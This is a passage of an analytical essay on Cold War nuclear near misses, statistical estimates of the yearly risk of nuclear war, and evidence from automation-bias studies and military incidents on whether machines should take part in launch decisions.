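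Both sets of interviews have weaknesses. The board's American and British witnesses could only infer what Soviet leaders thought. Miles's witnesses were in a better position to know, and several were senior enough to have heard about a serious alarm, but some had reason to present the Soviet command as calm and competent. For example, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former General Staff officer, accused the defector Gordievsky of inventing stories to improve his standing in the West, which he might well have said whether or not it was true.

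The National Security Archive (2018) has published Soviet documents that challenge Miles's view. In one, a speech, Yuri Andropov warned of a real risk of war. But he gave it as head of the KGB, before he became Soviet leader in November 1982, so it cannot show what he thought of Able Archer. An article in a General Staff journal from February 1984 complained that NATO exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparations for an attack. This is better evidence that Soviet officers were worried an exercise could hide an attack, but it doesn't show that they believed this one did.

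The evidence indicates an unusual Soviet military alert and real anxiety about American intentions, but it does not show that the Politburo feared an imminent attack or that anyone was close to ordering a launch. The State Department's historians were even more cautious, writing that the reason for the Soviet reaction "remains unclear".

### If the Americans had raised their alert

When Perroots saw the first reports, General Billy Minter, who commanded the American air forces in Europe, asked him whether to put real forces on a higher alert. Perroots advised against it because there was too little evidence. He later wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known the intelligence that arrived after the exercise. The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". A press account reproduced by the National Security Archive credits him with recognising that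 escalation might trigger a war, but he does not claim that foresight in his memo.

According to Gordievsky, KGB analysts expected a Western attack to begin from the alert stage NATO was then simulating. If American crews had begun arming their aircraft, Soviet commanders might have taken this as confirmation and put more forces on alert. Minter would then have had a stronger reason to raise his own alert again.

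Several barriers would still have remained. Miles argues that a pre-emptive strike needed the Politburo's involvement. Soviet officers also monitored the communications NATO would have used to release its nuclear weapons, and believed they would recognise a real order. In September the General Staff had accepted Petrov's judgement that a missile warning was false, which suggests it did not jump to conclusions. These barriers would probably have held after one American alert, but would have been less reliable after several rounds of alerts, especially as Andropov was seriously ill and governing from bed.

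Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, largely accepts Miles's account but warns against taking it as proof that deterrence is stable. Soviet observers had seen similar exercises every year and knew much of the script, so Able Archer tested their nerves less than a surprise would have. Torigian considers the Petrov alarm a more revealing test.

Belief in a near miss can affect policy even if the danger was small. A week after the exercise, President Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about an attack that the United States ought to reassure them. Kalanyos (2026) argues in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, based on the events of 1983, that experience of nuclear luck can make leaders more careful. This is a counterexample to the overconfidence that worries Pelopidas. But Reagan's former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said that the president had long planned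 to turn to diplomacy and that Gordievsky's reports did not cause the change.

### Which records could settle more

The most useful records on B-59 would be the closed Russian files on Operation Kama, the submarine deployment. A log or an interview from soon after the voyage could show whether Savitsky gave an order about the nuclear torpedo and whether the crew began to carry it out.

The original Soviet alert orders would be the most useful evidence on Able Archer. They could show whether commanders cited a feared attack, the exercise itself or the 7 November holiday, the reason some missile crews remember hearing. Notes of Andropov's conversations that week could show whether he knew. A copy of Gordievsky's telegram would show whether the KGB was passing on a rumour or warning of an attack it believed in.

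Some of the missing evidence is in the West. The intercepted communications in the 1990 report remain mostly secret, as does a British intelligence report on the episode. Gordon Barrass, who served on the British committee that prepared it, has described it as more reassuring than the American one. The State Department removed 15 pages about Able Archer, including Perroots's memo, from its official history after an appeals court upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original memo. The National Security Archive (2025) has republished the deleted pages.

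## What 81 years without nuclear war say about the yearly risk

Even with a worryingly high yearly risk, the world could easily have gone 81 years without nuclear war, so the record doesn't prove that the danger is small.

Suppose that the chance of a nuclear war starting is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of 81 quiet years in a row is then

(1 − p)^81.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of nuclear war in the next 100 years |
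|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.02% | Almost 100% |

The chance of going 81 years without nuclear war is 92 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, and 44 per cent if it is 1 per cent. Someone who started out thinking these two yearly risks equally likely should now be about 68 per cent confident in the lower one. That is a small gain, given how much the two differ in the risk they imply for the next century. The record is much better evidence against high risks. It is about eleven times as likely with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as with 3 per cent, and it practically rules out 10 per cent.

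Statisticians often report an upper bound, the yearly risk that would leave only a 5 per cent chance of going so long without an event. For 81 years, that is 1 − 0.05^(1/81), or about 3.6 per cent a year. The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, can give a single best guess. After n years without an event, it puts the chance of one in the next year at 1/(n + 2). For 81 years this is 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent.

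Laplace's rule assumes that before 1945 every yearly risk from zero to 100 per cent was equally likely, which few people would accept for nuclear war. Suppose someone thought the risk was as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent as between 0.1 and 1 per cent, or between 1 and 10 per cent. After 81 years without nuclear war, their average estimate would be about 0.3 per cent, a quarter of Laplace's figure.

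Peter and Josh, two contributors to an online debate about forecasting nuclear war, describe a similar problem with lists of possible outcomes. If a list has five versions of a contained conflict and one of a large-scale nuclear war, and each item gets the same starting probability, large-scale war looks improbable before anyone considers any evidence.

### The risk changes from year to year

The risk of nuclear war has varied over time, although assuming a constant risk makes the calculation easier. The danger was clearly higher in October 1962 than in most other months. Until 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, so a two-sided nuclear war was impossible.

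If the risk varies from year to year, 81 years without nuclear war are evidence only about the total risk over the whole period. One year with a one in three chance of war and 80 years at 0.5 per cent a year would give a 45 per cent chance of no war, almost the same as 81 years at 1 per cent. We can't tell from the record alone whether most governments should concentrate on preventing crises, as in the first case, or worry more about everyday operations, as in the second.

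The starting date also affects the estimates slightly. Martin Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2021) counts from 1955, by which time both superpowers had thousands of warheads. That leaves 71 years without nuclear war, which raises the upper bound to 4.1 per cent and Laplace's estimate to 1.4 per cent.

Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. He still uses a constant risk for the future, because nobody knows when the next such month will come. That is reasonable for an average over many decades but doesn't help much in estimating the risk in any particular year.

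### Hellman's teetering coin

Hellman tries to learn more from the record by looking at what happened within each year. He compares a year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war and tails means none. Every toss since 1955 has come up tails. This would suggest that the coin was heavily weighted towards tails if it had always fallen flat at once, but if it sometimes teetered on its edge first, heads was probably more likely than the results alone suggest. He thinks it teetered in 1962, and less dramatically in several other years.

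Engineers use the same idea to estimate the risk of disasters that have not yet happened. Before July 2000, no passenger had died in a crash of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Then a tyre burst on the runway and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Concorde's tyres had been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate on ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. The first two steps towards the disaster had happened repeatedly, and Hellman argues that a proper analysis might have grounded the fleet.

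He puts the risk of nuclear war at around 1 per cent a year, by which he means anything from a third of a per cent to 3 per cent. He gets there by ruling out figures ten times higher and ten times lower. A risk of 10 per cent does not fit so many years without nuclear war. A risk of 0.1 per cent, he argues, would mean that the world could go on as it is for about 1,000 years before war became a serious prospect. With one crisis like Cuba every 66 years, that period would contain about 15, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

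Hellman's argument against a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent is weaker than it looks. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war within 1,000 years is 63 per cent, so a war in one of 15 crises is what we should expect. The same reasoning works better against much smaller figures, such as one in 100,000.

His estimate also depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk at one in 100. If such a crisis comes once in 66 years, the yearly risk of war from them is about 0.76 per cent at even odds and 0.015 per cent on Bundy's figure. The rate of one in 66 years is itself based on a single crisis, so the usual 95 per cent range would run from about one crisis in 12 years to one in 2,600.

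Some of Hellman's inputs are very rough. He suggests a chance of around 25 per cent that the submarine B-59 would use its nuclear torpedo, partly because one of the two officers involved reportedly wanted to. Witnesses disagree about whether the captain came that close to using it.

### What ten near misses would show

The same method applies to a list of incidents. Suppose there were ten near misses, and each had a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. The chance that none of them did would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so such a history would not be surprising. But the result depends almost entirely on the 5 per cent, which is an assumption.

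| Chance of war in each incident | Chance that all ten end well | Equivalent yearly risk over 81 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.7% |

Readers who agree with Tertrais that none of the incidents came close to nuclear war might choose the top row, while those who accept Lewis and colleagues' account of repeated good luck might choose a lower one.

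Finding more near misses does not necessarily raise the estimate, because an error that somebody caught is evidence both that errors happen and that people catch them. Suppose there were 10 serious false alarms in 81 years and officers caught them all. Laplace's rule gives a one in 12 chance that they will miss the next. With an alarm about every eight years, the risk is about 1.0 per cent a year. If there had been 100 alarms, all caught, alarms would be ten times as frequent, but the chance of missing the next one would fall to one in 102. The yearly risk would be 1.2 per cent, almost the same.

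Counting caught errors alone therefore adds very little to an estimate based on the years without nuclear war. A better estimate would also consider the barriers to war that remained each time an error was caught.

### Models of false alarms

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a model of this kind in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The model multiplies the probabilities of failures that must all happen, and adds the rates of different routes to war when any one of them would be enough. It covers only a war between the United States and Russia in which one side mistakes a false alarm, or a terrorist's nuclear attack, for an attack by the other.

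In the model, a false alarm has to pass through the American system of conference calls until it reaches the leader, who must then decide to launch. The main inputs were:

- a chance of between 0 and 6 per cent a year, most likely 2 per cent, of a crisis like the one over Cuba, lasting 13 to 30 days;
- between 43 and 255 routine alarm conferences a year, and either none or two at the level of senior commanders, from American records for 1977 to 1983;
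- chances that an alarm would reach the leader and that the leader would launch, both inferred from the absence of such failures so far.

The computer drew values from these ranges 10,000 times. The median result was a 0.9 per cent yearly risk of inadvertent war, the mean was 2 per cent, and 90 per cent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent. The mean is higher than the median because a minority of the draws produced very high risks. A second version assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, and the median fell to 0.3 per cent and the mean to 1 per cent.

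The estimate for the last step, a leader's decision to launch, is the weakest. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led a leader to consider launching, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. For steps that had never failed, they used the same starting assumption as Laplace. With one such alarm and no launch, that assumption gives an average chance of one in three that a leader would launch at the next alarm. Few people who have studied such leaders would put the chance that high, but a single case is too little data to rule it out.

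They warned that some of their rates were probably too high, and that the model might still understate the total risk because it left out other things that could go wrong. They trusted its comparisons more. For example, if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent, because leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm.

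The median is close to Hellman's 1 per cent, but this is weak confirmation because the 2013 model took its crisis rate from Hellman's earlier work. His figure also covers every route to a major nuclear war, so if both estimates were right, false alarms between two countries would account for nearly all the danger.

Two of the model's builders were more cautious five years later. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could begin. In some, a state knowingly strikes first, and in others it strikes first because it wrongly believes it is retaliating. The paper also lists 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, and matches them to the scenarios. Baum and his colleagues gave no probability, because that would have required judging how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about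 that. They thought any figure would need considerable guesswork and would probably be quite wrong.

Scouras (2021) reaches a similar position in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a book from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory that includes Hellman's chapter. The book brings together four methods: historical case studies, expert judgement, the engineering approach that Hellman uses, and complex systems theory. Scouras gives no overall estimate of the risk. He finds that existing estimates differ widely and are all of questionable validity, because they rest on intuition or very simple analysis. He still thinks the risk is worth assessing, since doing so can show which dangers need attention even if the total stays uncertain.

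### What experts and forecasters think

Another approach is to ask experts and skilled forecasters. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045 at 5 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. A sample of the American public said 10 per cent.

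Spread evenly over about 20 years, these answers come to 0.26, 0.05 and 0.5 per cent a year. They do not include smaller nuclear wars, so the risk of any nuclear use could be higher. The table compares them with earlier estimates, including several surveys that Williams and colleagues collected and a 2022 forecast, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, from the online prediction platform Metaculus.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly risk | Status |
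|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear use in combat by 2047 | 0.7% | History |
| Lugar survey of 79 experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 2.2% | History |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | US–Russian war through a false alarm | 0.9% (0.02–7%) | History |
| Hellman, 2021 | Major nuclear war | About 1% (0.3–3%) | History |
| Metaculus, 2022 | Full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022 | 0.35% | History |
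| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | At least 10% of humanity killed by 2100 | 0.11% (experts), 0.05% (superforecasters) | History |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | 0.26% (experts), 0.05% (superforecasters) | Newest |

The older figures show what people thought at the time, not today's risk. The Lugar survey also concerned a different danger, since 79 per cent of its respondents expected any such attack to come from terrorists. No attack came in those ten years, but that does not prove the respondents wrong, because they had put the chance of one at only 20 per cent.

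It is hard to say whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters. The experts know more about the weapons and the countries, but people who think nuclear war is likely may be more inclined to study it. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were soon known, and nobody has tested them on rare disasters decades away. Peter and Josh point out that there has been too little nuclear war to validate any particular model of the risk.

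The reasons people gave are more informative than the medians. More worried participants pointed to wars involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control, while the others stressed the long success of deterrence and better safety. The median participant thought violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a catastrophe, and the median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. An accidental nuclear explosion would not have changed the median forecast, which suggests most participants worry more about conflicts than about weapons accidents.

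### Only survivors can look back

All these calculations treat the 81 years without nuclear war as an ordinary observation. A selection effect might distort this record, because people killed in a nuclear war could not study it.

The argument was first applied to disasters that leave nobody alive. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) considered events such as a cosmic accident that destroys the Earth. They argued that the planet's survival for more than four billion years gives a false sense of security about how rare such events are, since observers will always find themselves on a planet that has survived, however often others are destroyed.

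They avoided the problem by using the age of the Earth relative to other planets. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on ones that formed early, before disaster had time to strike. The Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that such a catastrophe happens to a planet at most about once in a billion years. They say this limit does not apply to nuclear war, which became possible only recently.

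Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave the selection effect its name and a formula. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period and Q the chance that humanity would survive it. Among histories with survivors, the share containing a catastrophe is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50 per cent and Q is 10 per cent, this comes to 9 per cent. Survivors who took their own past as typical would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. The underestimate shrinks to nothing as Q rises towards 100 per cent.

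Ćirković and colleagues mention nuclear war but concentrate on natural disasters. A nuclear war would almost certainly leave survivors, so the selection effect is only partial. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that nuclear war is a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one.

To see how large this effect might be, suppose there are 100 worlds, each with 100 observers and a 1 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war. After 81 years, about 44 worlds have had no nuclear war and 56 have had one. If each war kills half the observers in its world, 4,400 people are alive in the worlds without a war and 2,800 in the others. About 61 per cent of the people alive would look back on 81 years without nuclear war, although only 44 per cent of the worlds avoided it.

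| Share of observers who survive a war | Share of living observers who see 81 quiet years, at 1% a year |
|---|---|
| All | 44% |
| 90% | 47% |
| Half | 61% |
| 10% | 89% |
| None | 100% |

If half survive, the corresponding figure for a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent rises from 92 to 96 per cent. The record then favours a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by 1.6 to one instead of 2.1 to one, and the upper bound rises from 3.6 to 4.4 per cent. This slightly weakens evidence that was already weak, but it matters much less than whether one assumes a 1 or a 5 per cent chance of war in each near miss.

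### Should survivors correct for having survived?

Some philosophers reject the correction altogether. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that beliefs should depend on the evidence people have, whether or not they could have had different evidence. He also argues that earlier papers neglect survival as evidence that the risk is low, and that including this evidence cancels the correction.

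Thomas makes the point with a Martian who watches the Earth from safety. The Martian would have been alive to see a catastrophe there, so no selection effect distorts its view. After a long quiet period, the Martian should conclude that catastrophes on Earth are probably rare. A human with the same records knows everything the Martian knows. The only difference is that the human can say "I am the human", and Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of the risk. By this argument, a human assessing the risk of nuclear war should use 44 per cent, as the Martian would.

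The dispute is about what people should believe before they know who they are. The figure of 61 per cent comes from treating a person as a random draw from the living observers at a given level of risk. But a lower risk leaves more observers alive, and some philosophers think that a person's own existence is evidence for a world with more people in it. In the example, an average of 96 per cent of observers remain alive at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, and 72 per cent at 1 per cent. Multiplying the corrected figures of 96 and 61 per cent by these shares gives the uncorrected 92 and 44 per cent again.

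Thomas prefers a simpler argument. He thinks ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on puzzles about people who do not know who they are, though he accepts that this step is controversial. *How to Select Observers* (2020) also concludes that, to a first approximation, the survival of our world so far involves no selection effect. Thomas's view is more convincing, since the Martian and the human seem to have the same evidence about nuclear war. On either view, the years without nuclear war are compatible with a wide range of risks.

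### What would narrow the range

Waiting will not make the yearly risk much clearer. If there is no nuclear war before 2045, the record will favour a risk of 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by about 2.5 to one, compared with 2.1 to one now. Reaching 20 to one would take about 330 years without nuclear war, counting from 1945.

Better data on false alarms would help sooner. Barrett and colleagues had to use American figures from 1977 to 1983, because the warning command had released none since the mid-1980s, and to assume that the Russian system behaved much the same way. Complete logs from both countries would most improve the estimates for the steps just below the leader, where the model relies most on assumptions.

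The decision to launch is harder to study. Hellman wants governments to declassify more war games, some of which have ended in global nuclear war. The results could show which situations lead players to escalate, although players who know that nobody will die may take more risks than a president would. Historians could also estimate how often major crises occur if they first agree on a definition.

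Forecasts of events that could lead to a nuclear war are easier to check than forecasts of the war itself. The median expert in the 2024 survey gave a 25 per cent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and the same chance that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by then. Two questions are too few to show who forecasts well, but asking several dozen every year and scoring the answers afterwards could show whether the experts or the superforecasters deserve more trust.

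## Do the near misses argue against letting machines decide?

People who want to keep lethal decisions in human hands often point to the near misses, and above all to Petrov's false alarm of 1983. Their argument has four steps:

1. A warning system reported an attack that was not happening.
2. An officer doubted the report for reasons that were not in the system's data.
3. A machine following its rules would have passed the alarm on or fired.
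4. People must therefore decide whether to use the weapons.

In 2026 the Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research centre, published a version of this argument about current military AI. It holds that newer systems are dangerous because they are faster, more confident and harder to understand than Petrov's console, and are built to shorten the time between detection and decision.

The false alarms clearly establish the first step. The second and third are true in only some cases. The conclusion also needs evidence that people do better than machines overall, not just in the incidents that are remembered.

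### Orlando's defence of human error

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, makes the strongest recent case for human judgement in "Salvific User Error" (*Survival*, April–May 2026). According to a Russian press summary in RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, he argues that a purely rational approach to deterrence leads to disaster. He takes from Brodie and Schelling the idea that deterrence needs time, communication and the chance to reassess, all of which depend on people. He thinks the hesitation caused by doubt and fear has helped keep deterrence stable.

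Orlando also argues that AI copes badly with new situations. Designers write procedures for events they foresee, but many false alarms come from events they didn't foresee, such as the rising moon in 1960. A person who senses that something is wrong can depart from the procedure. Orlando thinks AI lacks the understanding of cause and effect needed to do this. Part of his evidence is dated, since he cites the puzzles that websites use to block bots and ChatGPT-4's inability to explain its reasoning.

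As Orlando's argument brings out, even a more capable machine would need permission to disregard its instructions in order to do what Petrov did, and the government that gave this permission could not be sure when the machine would use it. Armed forces already face this problem with officers, but they have long experience of how officers behave.

Orlando would let AI analyse data and make nuclear systems more reliable, but not decide on a launch. He expects that some states may automate the decision anyway, and that attackers who suspected this would be more cautious. Yet he concludes that automation would make nuclear states no safer. Both can be true if these states can already deter an attack, because making attackers more cautious would then add little to their safety.

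He overstates some of the history. He writes that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch, but nobody knows what they would have done. Dismissing the 1960 alarm also didn't require anyone to break a rule.

### Could a better machine have rejected the same alarms?

One way to test the third step is to ask what counted against each alarm and whether software could have used the same evidence.

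| False alarm | Evidence against it | Could software have used it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | The system predicted no impact points | Yes, with a simple rule |
| NORAD, 1979 | Satellites and radars showed no launches | Yes, if it read the sensors directly |
| NORAD, 1980 | The sensors showed nothing and the screens disagreed | Yes |
| Serpukhov-15, 1983 | Only five missiles, no visible trails, doubts about the satellites | Partly |
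| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | The rocket flew away from Russia | Yes, after a few minutes |

In four of the five cases, a program that compared several sensors and tracked the missiles' paths could probably have rejected the alarm. Petrov's is the only case in which an officer clearly relied on more than that, and even he used the number of missiles shown on his screen. A programmer could have written a rule to distrust any attack of fewer than 50 missiles. But an enemy who learned of the rule could fire 49, and Russian officers in 1995 had reason to fear an attack that began with a single missile. Petrov's rule of thumb was safer because no enemy could have known he would use it.

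The security scholar Herbert Lin disagrees about the 1979 alarm. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), he argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken it for a real attack. He reasons that a realistic exercise would include everything the sensors should report in a war, so someone had to look beyond the sensor data to see the mistake. But officers recognised the mistake because the simulated data had bypassed the sensors. An AI connected directly to the satellites and radars would have had the same evidence. One that received only the processed data would have been fooled, and it might have been especially confident if engineers had trained it on exercises.

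### The officers who were right

People caused some of the alarms and came close to acting on others. Russian officials failed to pass on Norway's notice of a rocket launch in 1995, Indian officers launched a missile into Pakistan by mistake, and the captain of the submarine B-59 probably called for his nuclear torpedo. Chatham House quotes an American general, James Kowalski, on the danger of accidents: "The greatest risk to my force is doing something stupid."

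Petrov is famous because he correctly judged a warning to be false. The near misses can show that officers rejected false warnings, but not that the same officers would have recognised a real one. No nuclear attack has come since 1945, so an officer who dismissed every warning would have had a perfect record, and so would a program that always printed "false alarm".

Lists of human errors can mislead in the other direction. *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?*, a NASA talk, argues that people also create safety, because written procedures have limits and operators fill the gaps. Investigators write reports when an operator fails, but seldom when someone notices a small problem and fixes it. A fair comparison between people and machines would have to count those fixes too.

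Even if Petrov's judgement was excellent, no government can count on having someone like him on duty, though it can arrange some of the conditions that helped him. He had a telephone in front of him rather than a launch key, and he knew the system well enough to suspect it. An officer with less time and less knowledge of the machine might be unable to do what he did, despite being in the room.

### Why it is hard to show that a machine would do better

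The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI where it predicts better than people. This principle is sensible, but applying it requires first establishing where AI does predict better.

A government would have to watch a machine reject about 3,000 independent false alarms in a row to be 95 per cent sure that the machine would wrongly confirm fewer than one in 1,000. American officers held 147 calls about a possible threat to North America over 18 months in 1979 and early 1980. At that rate the test would take about 30 years, or more than 1,000 years if it counted only the alarms that reached senior commanders.

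Engineers could use simulated alarms instead, but only for faults they had already thought of. Missile tests provide enough data for a machine to learn to detect a launch, but there is no data on how a nuclear attack begins. Nobody can test officers on real attacks either, so the lack of data does not by itself favour people. Still, a government that replaced its officers would be giving up a procedure with decades of experience behind it for one with none.

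The problem is harder when an enemy tries to deceive the machine. According to AI Frontiers, engineers have found it very difficult to make AI robust against deliberate deception. An enemy who stole a copy of a warning program could test thousands of false signals on it until one worked, which is impossible with a particular duty officer. People are also easy to deceive, but they do not all react alike. In 1962, only one of the two officers who received the false Penkovsky signal reported it.

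Two copies of the same program would have given the same answer, so a second copy offers no protection if the first is wrong. A machine is a useful check on another only if it differs in design, training data or sensors. Consistency is an advantage when the answer is right, and engineers who find a fault can correct every copy at once.

### Experiments on automation bias

Many proposals avoid these problems by letting the machine advise while a person decides. This works only if the person can reject bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make one doubt it. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

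*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) reports an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they saw ten partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could keep or change their answer.

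Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate background, and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. However, the measure counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants had also scored only about 53 per cent in practice rounds, where guessing would give 50, so many had good reason to take advice.

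*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the same task to compare 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, tested in 2025, with the 702 civilians in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results use only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

| | Young civilians, 2022 | West Point cadets, 2025 |
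|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Trials counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the most useful, because the percentages above it are shares of all counted trials, including those with correct advice. It also allows for differences in practice scores and background knowledge of AI. Cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to follow wrong advice, but they still did so about one time in twelve. They also responded more to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that testing had been extensive and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still under way. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference.

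The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably too high, because the study seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who then had no reason to change anything. Kahn and colleagues say they counted trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, and they report 516. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind. The study therefore counted almost all of them.

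The cadets were volunteers who earned a small course bonus, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The two surveys were three years apart, and Kahn and colleagues cannot say whether training explains the difference. They also could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

### More reliable machines and less careful people

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This matters for nuclear warning, where Soviet and American officers dismissed false alarms partly because they had seen so many.

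Suppose an old system gives 20 serious false alarms in a decade and officers wrongly accept one in 1,000. The expected number of accepted false alarms is 0.02 per decade. A better system gives only two, but officers have learned to trust it and accept one in 50. The expected number is now 0.04, so the risk has doubled even though the system gives a tenth as many false alarms. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a government must know how its officers react to a new system as well as how often the system fails.

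Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that bias may decline as people gain experience with AI. This is plausible for most uses, because people see the machine's mistakes and learn from them. But a president who receives an attack warning will probably never have received one before. McDermott warns that AI could also worsen the biases leaders already have. Slovic and Lin (2026) add in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

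### Patriot, Vincennes and Minab

Lethal systems outside the nuclear field provide evidence about how people and machines work together in war.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet in separate incidents, killing three airmen. The Patriot system tracks incoming objects and helps its crew tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in these automated functions and partly to an organisation that relied on the automated settings by default. The crews may have shown automation bias, but they were also working as their organisation expected. Training operators to be sceptical would not have been enough if standard procedure was to trust the machine.

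In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. This is almost the reverse of the Petrov story, because here the men who distrusted the machine were wrong. A rule against firing on anything the system identified as civilian would have saved everyone aboard.

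The most recent case is also the least clear. In 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. American forces were using Maven, a system that combines data from many sources to help identify targets. Press reports blame old intelligence and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which supplies Maven, disputes that its software was at fault.

If the intelligence was out of date, a human planner with the same file could have made the same mistake, as planners did long before AI. But speed may have reduced the chance of catching it. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that Maven got information to senior commanders for decision within minutes during this war, instead of hours or days. Before the war, 20 people in an American army corps used Maven to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. The smaller team has far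 fewer people who might know or find out that a building has become a school. Press reports alone cannot show whether anyone at Minab deferred to a machine against contrary evidence. If a commander approved the strike, the case is better evidence that human approval alone does not prevent a terrible mistake.

### Which tasks could a machine take over?

"Letting machines decide" covers several tasks, and the near misses support different answers for different tasks. SIPRI finds broad agreement among states that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but states have not clearly defined which actions this includes.

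| Task | What it involves | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Detecting a launch and tracking it | Automation, with independent kinds of sensor |
| Assessing | Judging whether the attack is real | Automated cross-checks, with officers who can see the raw data |
| Recommending | Proposing a response | Caution, because nobody can check the advice in time |
| Authorising | Deciding to use the weapon | Human decision, with time to judge |
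| Executing | Carrying out the order | Automatic locks that prevent use, but no automatic launch |

Machines already do most of the sensing, and no officer could replace them. The moon alarm and Petrov's alarm both began with sensing errors, so the best protection is a second type of sensor that would not give the same false reading from the moon or sunlight.

Better software could help most with assessment. In 1979 and 1980, it could have shown every command post within seconds that the satellites and radars had detected no attack. It would be safer still to let the software lower confidence in an alarm but not confirm an attack by itself. But a fault or an enemy hacker might then suppress a genuine warning. A state with missile submarines at sea could accept this risk more easily than one that depends on launching before enemy warheads land.

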